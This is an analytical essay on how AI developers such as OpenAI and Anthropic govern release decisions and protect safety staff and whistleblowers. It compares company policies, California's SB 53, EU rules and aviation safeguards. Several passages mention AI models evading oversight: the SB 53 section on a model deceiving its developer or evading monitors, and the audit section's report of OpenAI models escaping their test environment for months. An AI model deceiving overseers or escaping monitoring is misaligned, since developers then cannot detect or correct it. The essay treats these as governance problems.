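At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards, then recommends whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A member who keeps recommending delays can lose the post at the end of the term without being given a reason.

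OpenAI's board is a stronger check. According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The committee can demand reports from management, but it can act only on objections that reach it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, decide whether to approve reports on the risks of its models. In 2024 the company gave the second post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff draft a report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft before it goes to the two executives. Once they approve it, they send the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have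 no financial stake in Anthropic. An objection can therefore reach the directors even if both executives reject it, though usually only after the executives have made their decision. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
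| Who makes the final decision? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What does the board see? | Its committee can review decisions and ask for reports | Risk reports, decisions, internal criticism and quarterly updates on reported breaches |
| Who receives reports of breaches? | Compliance team, directly or through an anonymous line | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director if the report concerns the officer |
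| Who checks that the company follows its rules? | The company, at least once a year | The company, and an outside reviewer about once a year |

It is harder to find out who supervises the safety staff. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to TNW, the company had moved safety back into its research organisation in July, so the people who judge the models now work in the same part of the company as those who build them.

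That may help safety staff follow the work closely, as TNW acknowledges. Boeing's experience suggests that such closeness does little harm if someone outside the design programme decides pay and promotion. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules say who decides those for safety staff.

Published rules can also become outdated as the organisation changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of release decisions. It also lists a head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes, although the person in that job has since moved to other work. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the 2025 framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

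Other developers have published less. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework names internal councils that may review its safety assessments, and Meta's framework leaves the decision to a leadership team. Neither framework describes how the company protects an employee who disagrees. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer.

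### Reporting a breach of the company's rules

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from concerns about AI safety. If an employee reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved, and the employee normally gets an update within 30 days. If the report is about safety, the compliance team conducts what the policy describes as a review, not a formal investigation. The team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's committee, or conclude that the company has already considered it.

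A review makes sense for a technical disagreement, since an employee can be wrong about a model without anyone having misbehaved, but less so when the company has broken its own rules. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, and treats a breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if it was intentional. An employee who discovers that managers skipped a required test may be sure of an investigation only by showing that the managers skipped it on purpose.

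OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company must be able to criticise poor work, but the two Boeing designees who said they had suffered retaliation were complaining about performance reviews, and a manager can easily describe a punitive review as honest feedback. OpenAI could have someone outside the manager's chain of command check any poor review given within a year of a safety report.

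Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly and to update the board each quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. According to its log of policy changes, in March 2026 it also published a procedure that lets employees who are unsure whether something is a breach ask informally, without accusing anyone.

It is hard to tell how well these protections work. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers. But *Call on AI Companies*, an earlier appeal to developers to publish their policies, found that many insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's system, and that no major AI company published figures on outcomes. Anthropic has disclosed some breaches found in its own review, such as completing a round of tests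 three days late in 2024. These disclosures are useful, but they don't show what happens when an employee raises an unwelcome concern.

### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns after a dispute about what former employees could say. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise it. For some employees, those shares were worth more than everything else they owned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released former employees from the restriction.

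In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public and protection against retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). A month later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts could penalise employees who spoke to federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

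OpenAI published its policy that October and expanded it in January 2026. It now tells employees that they may go to a government authority without informing the company. Anthropic promises that no agreement with employees will prevent them from raising safety concerns publicly. The letter's most ambitious request was that companies accept public disclosure of confidential information when internal channels fail. The laws passed since then offer little protection for such disclosures.

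### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, has protected safety staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

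The law bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

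Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. It must send its officers and directors quarterly summaries of the reports and its responses, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Officers and directors accused in a report do not receive those summaries. The summaries let directors learn of objections that management has dismissed, though possibly long after the release.

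SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who could notice a danger. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts protected a much wider group, including contractors. An engineer who trains a model and sees it evade its monitors may have no protection under SB 53 for reporting a danger, because assessing such risks is someone else's job. Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that all employees can probably use the internal channel to report a violation of the law, and that California's general whistleblower law protects them when they do. The main gap is therefore in protection for reporting a dangerous release that breaks no law.

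Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can award legal fees if the employee wins. Each side has to prove the same things as under AIR21, the whistleblower law for aviation employees. SB 53 provides no fine for the manager responsible.

The attorney general's office also needs people who can understand the reports. It has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, which should give the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

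### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. Safety staff in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law, which covers employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it is not limited to particular jobs.

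The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool that lets people report a developer anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Employees may go to the press only in limited cases, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

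Transformer suggests that Americans might take their concerns to Europe if they have no expert authority to turn to at home. The AI Office can use such a report, but it would have trouble protecting the person who sent it. If the employer retaliated, an employee in Dublin could rely on Irish law, but a colleague in San Francisco who sent the same report would probably depend on American law. Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often anyone has used the office's reporting tool.

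A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would solve part of this problem by protecting employees and contractors in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and later go to court for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

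### The OpenAI firings and trade secrets

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They denied mishandling information and accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

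Safety researchers fired by OpenAI addressed an open letter to the company's safety committees, among others. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports their warning that OpenAI's statements had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had previously been normal. OpenAI said it had acted after an investigation and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

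The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but the case points to a gap in protection that matters either way. SB 53 and OpenAI's policy both protect reports to government and to suitable people inside the company. Neither protects reports to a private evaluator such as METR, even though evaluators often understand the problem better than an official would. A safety researcher who wants an outside expert's opinion therefore needs the company's permission, which it may be least willing to give when the matter is embarrassing.

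Developers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a document about a model's training could help a competitor and a list of weaknesses in its safeguards could help a criminal. American law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This exception does little for an employee who thinks a release is dangerous but lawful. The EU directive goes further by treating a protected report as a lawful disclosure even if it contains trade secrets.

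An employee can often avoid copying secret files by telling the authority which ones to ask for. The authority then needs the power to demand them, which the AI Office has and the American testing centre lacks. Developers could also keep a written list of which outside evaluators safety staff may talk to, and about which subjects, so that staff are not accused of leaking for having an ordinary technical conversation.

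### Transferring the aviation safeguards

No regulator has delegated anything to safety staff at AI developers, so some of the aviation rules have nothing to apply to.

| Aviation safeguard | Possible version for safety staff | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator approves named staff | Approval of the head of safety's appointment and removal | A law for a regulator to do it; independent directors could do it now |
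| Ban on interference, with fines for managers | Ban on pressing anyone who signs a required risk assessment | A law for the fines; a company could discipline managers now |
| Free contact with the regulator | Staff may ask government testers for advice without permission | Company permission now; a law to make the protection secure |
| Anonymous yearly survey | An outside firm asks the same questions each year and publishes the answers | Company decision |
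| Pay set outside the product line | Independent directors set the pay of senior safety staff | Company decision |

Requiring a regulator to approve safety staff is the weakest of the possible safeguards at present. The FAA's power to approve unit members is better at keeping out unqualified people than people who would defer to their employer. The American testing centre's own independence is also in doubt, and an official who could veto a developer's choice of head of safety might use that power to get someone agreeable appointed.

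Control over removal would protect safety staff more. In Britain, a bank needs regulators' approval to appoint a chief risk officer, and under EU banking rules a large bank cannot remove its head of risk without the approval of the directors who supervise management. An AI developer could adopt the EU rule immediately. The directors would sometimes side with the chief executive, but they would at least hear why the head of safety was being removed.

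A ban on interference needs a precise definition of the work it protects. An FAA unit member has a list of delegated functions, but a safety researcher may both write tests and help improve the product. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries when they release new frontier models. A legislature could require a named employee to sign each of these assessments and forbid anyone to press that employee to change it. The law should make clear that colleagues may dispute the evidence, because Boeing's employees became reluctant to talk to unit members when they were unsure what counted as interference.

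Personal fines would matter most when the company stands to gain a lot. A developer could treat a fine of $1 million, the maximum for a violation of SB 53, as a small cost of releasing a valuable model on time. A manager who had to pay even $50,000 personally might think harder about breaking the law.

Safety staff should be free to talk to a regulator even when they have no complaint to make. SB 53 protects a safety researcher who reports a serious danger, but an FAA unit member may also call just to ask whether a method is acceptable. Developers already have agreements with government testers in the United States and Britain, and could add a clause that lets safety staff speak freely to those testers. The testers would need clear instructions about what to do if they heard anything worrying, since they do not normally handle employees' complaints.

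The yearly survey is cheap, and the EU code of practice already treats anonymous surveys as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. The survey's main weakness is that safety teams are small. More than 500 people answered Boeing's 2016 survey, but if 10 percent of a 40-person safety team report pressure, a manager may guess who the four are. An outside firm could combine the results from several teams or developers before publishing them. It should also keep the questions the same, or the answers will be as hard to compare as Boeing's.

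### Shares and unvested pay

Setting pay outside the product line would protect AI safety staff less than it protects Boeing's designees, because AI safety staff usually receive a large part of their pay in company shares. Those shares lose value if a safety problem delays an important product, no matter who set the award. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to TNW, so a release decision could soon affect a share price that employees see every day.

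Suppose a safety lead holds $4 million in company shares and would forfeit the unvested half on leaving. If a delayed release lowers the share price by 2 percent, the lead loses $80,000. If the company dismisses the lead in a dispute over the delay, the lead loses $2 million, 25 times as much. In this example, the shares give the company power over the lead mainly through the threat of dismissal, but most reform proposals concentrate on the share price.

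A developer could reduce that threat by letting safety staff keep vesting for a year after a dismissal, unless independent directors found serious misconduct. If the equity vested evenly over four years, someone with two years left would keep half of the $2 million. A more cautious company could also let senior safety staff sell vested shares on a fixed timetable, so less of their wealth depended on the next release. This is harder in a private company, where employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale.

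Paying safety staff entirely in cash rather than partly in shares would remove this conflict of interest, but many would refuse. An employee who gave up shares that later rose tenfold would regret it, and developers might struggle to keep good people in safety jobs. Shares also give staff some reason to worry about a disaster that would ruin the company, but this incentive is weak because most of the damage would fall on other people.

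The case for paying safety staff in cash rather than shares is strongest for whoever approves releases. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from holding any financial interest in the company, but a founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer is likely to have a large stake in it. A company could pay the person who approves releases mainly in cash, or at least require a director without a large shareholding to approve them too.

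### A disputed release, day by day

A hypothetical Californian developer has rules similar to OpenAI's. Ten days before a launch, its safety lead concludes that the new model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided and asks for a delay. The chief executive thinks the tests overstate the danger.

| Day | Present rules | Aviation-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lead reports the test results | Lead reports the results and declines to sign the required finding |
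| 2 | Advisory group recommends more tests | Advisory group recommends more tests |
| 4 | Chief executive accepts the risk | Chief executive cannot release without the finding, and appeals to the regulator |
| 5 | Lead uses the anonymous channel | Regulator interviews the lead before hearing the company |
| 10 | Company releases the model | Model stays unreleased |
| About 35 | Lead receives the first monthly update | Regulator's deadline for a decision |
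| Up to about 95 | Directors receive the quarterly summary | Investigation of any interference complaint continues |

Under current rules, every deadline SB 53 sets for the internal channel can fall after the release. The lead can write to the attorney general on day five, but the company needs no state approval to go ahead with the release. The board's committee is the only body in this example that could act in time. The lead would have to go to it directly, and the chief executive might resent that for years.

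If the company then dismisses the lead, the lead can sue under SB 53 but would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a catastrophic danger. A well-documented test result should help, but a court may find it hard to judge whether a model could cause a billion dollars of damage when it has not yet done so.

The two executives may disagree in good faith because they bear different costs. Suppose a month's delay would cost the company $40 million and might prevent a cyberattack that would cause $1 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile for society if the chance of preventing the attack is above 4 percent (40 ÷ 1,000). But the company pays for the delay, while hospitals, banks and other victims would bear most of the damage, so a chief executive who put the chance at 10 percent might still prefer to release without delay.

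The safety lead has the opposite bias, because people would blame the lead for approving a model that did harm, but hardly anyone would notice if a harmless model came out a month late. The aviation-style rule therefore shouldn't give the lead the last word. It sends the dispute to a regulator, which would have to decide within 20 business days of the appeal and record its reasons. FAA managers sometimes overruled unit members without consulting them, and an AI regulator under political pressure could easily do the same.

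Only a legislature could create such a rule, because it would make releasing the model without the finding unlawful. A developer could adopt a weaker version now. For example, an objection from the head of safety could pause a release for ten working days unless the independent directors voted to lift the pause and recorded their reasons.

A voluntary commitment to pause is weak because the company can abandon it. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little point in stopping alone while competitors continued, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. The reasoning is defensible, but safety researchers can no longer rely on the pledge when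 they argue with management.

SB 53 could make such promises somewhat harder to break. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. If the company wrote the ten-day pause into that framework, ignoring an objection would breach California law. The company could still remove the pause later, but it would have to publish the change and explain it within 30 days.

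### Internal audit and outside assessors

A large company usually has an internal audit department, which checks whether other departments follow the rules and reports to directors. AI developers are beginning to need something similar. Under the EU code of practice, they should make someone responsible for assurance about how they manage serious risks, and the White House accord provides for an internal team that checks whether controls work.

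Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, because this has often failed in other industries. They want outside auditors to examine a developer's safety decisions as well as its models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, accepts in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can confirm a company's results or test a model in new ways, but says they can't replace internal safety work, because employees know the systems and how the company built them. It adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments securely.

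The attack on Hugging Face supports the developers' point about knowledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. But knowledge was not enough either, since OpenAI's models had been escaping their test environment for months before anyone noticed, according to TNW. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees, which would also bring Apollo more work.

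Internal auditors and safety staff are better placed than an outside assessor to find a problem, but the assessor has more freedom to tell the public about it, so each could help the other. A developer could give its outside assessor a list of every safety objection employees raised that year and how the company responded. The assessor would examine the most serious objections and a random sample of the rest, and speak privately to the people who raised them. This would cost little compared with testing a model, and managers who overruled an objection would know that someone outside the company might ask why.

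The assessor would also have to find objections that never reached the list. It couldn't find these in the company's records, so it would need to interview safety staff it chose itself, including some who had recently left.

In November 2026, OpenAI started a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for talking to employees and settling disputes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After the October dismissals, employees will probably be careful about what they tell the assessors unless OpenAI states in writing that it will not treat those conversations as leaks.
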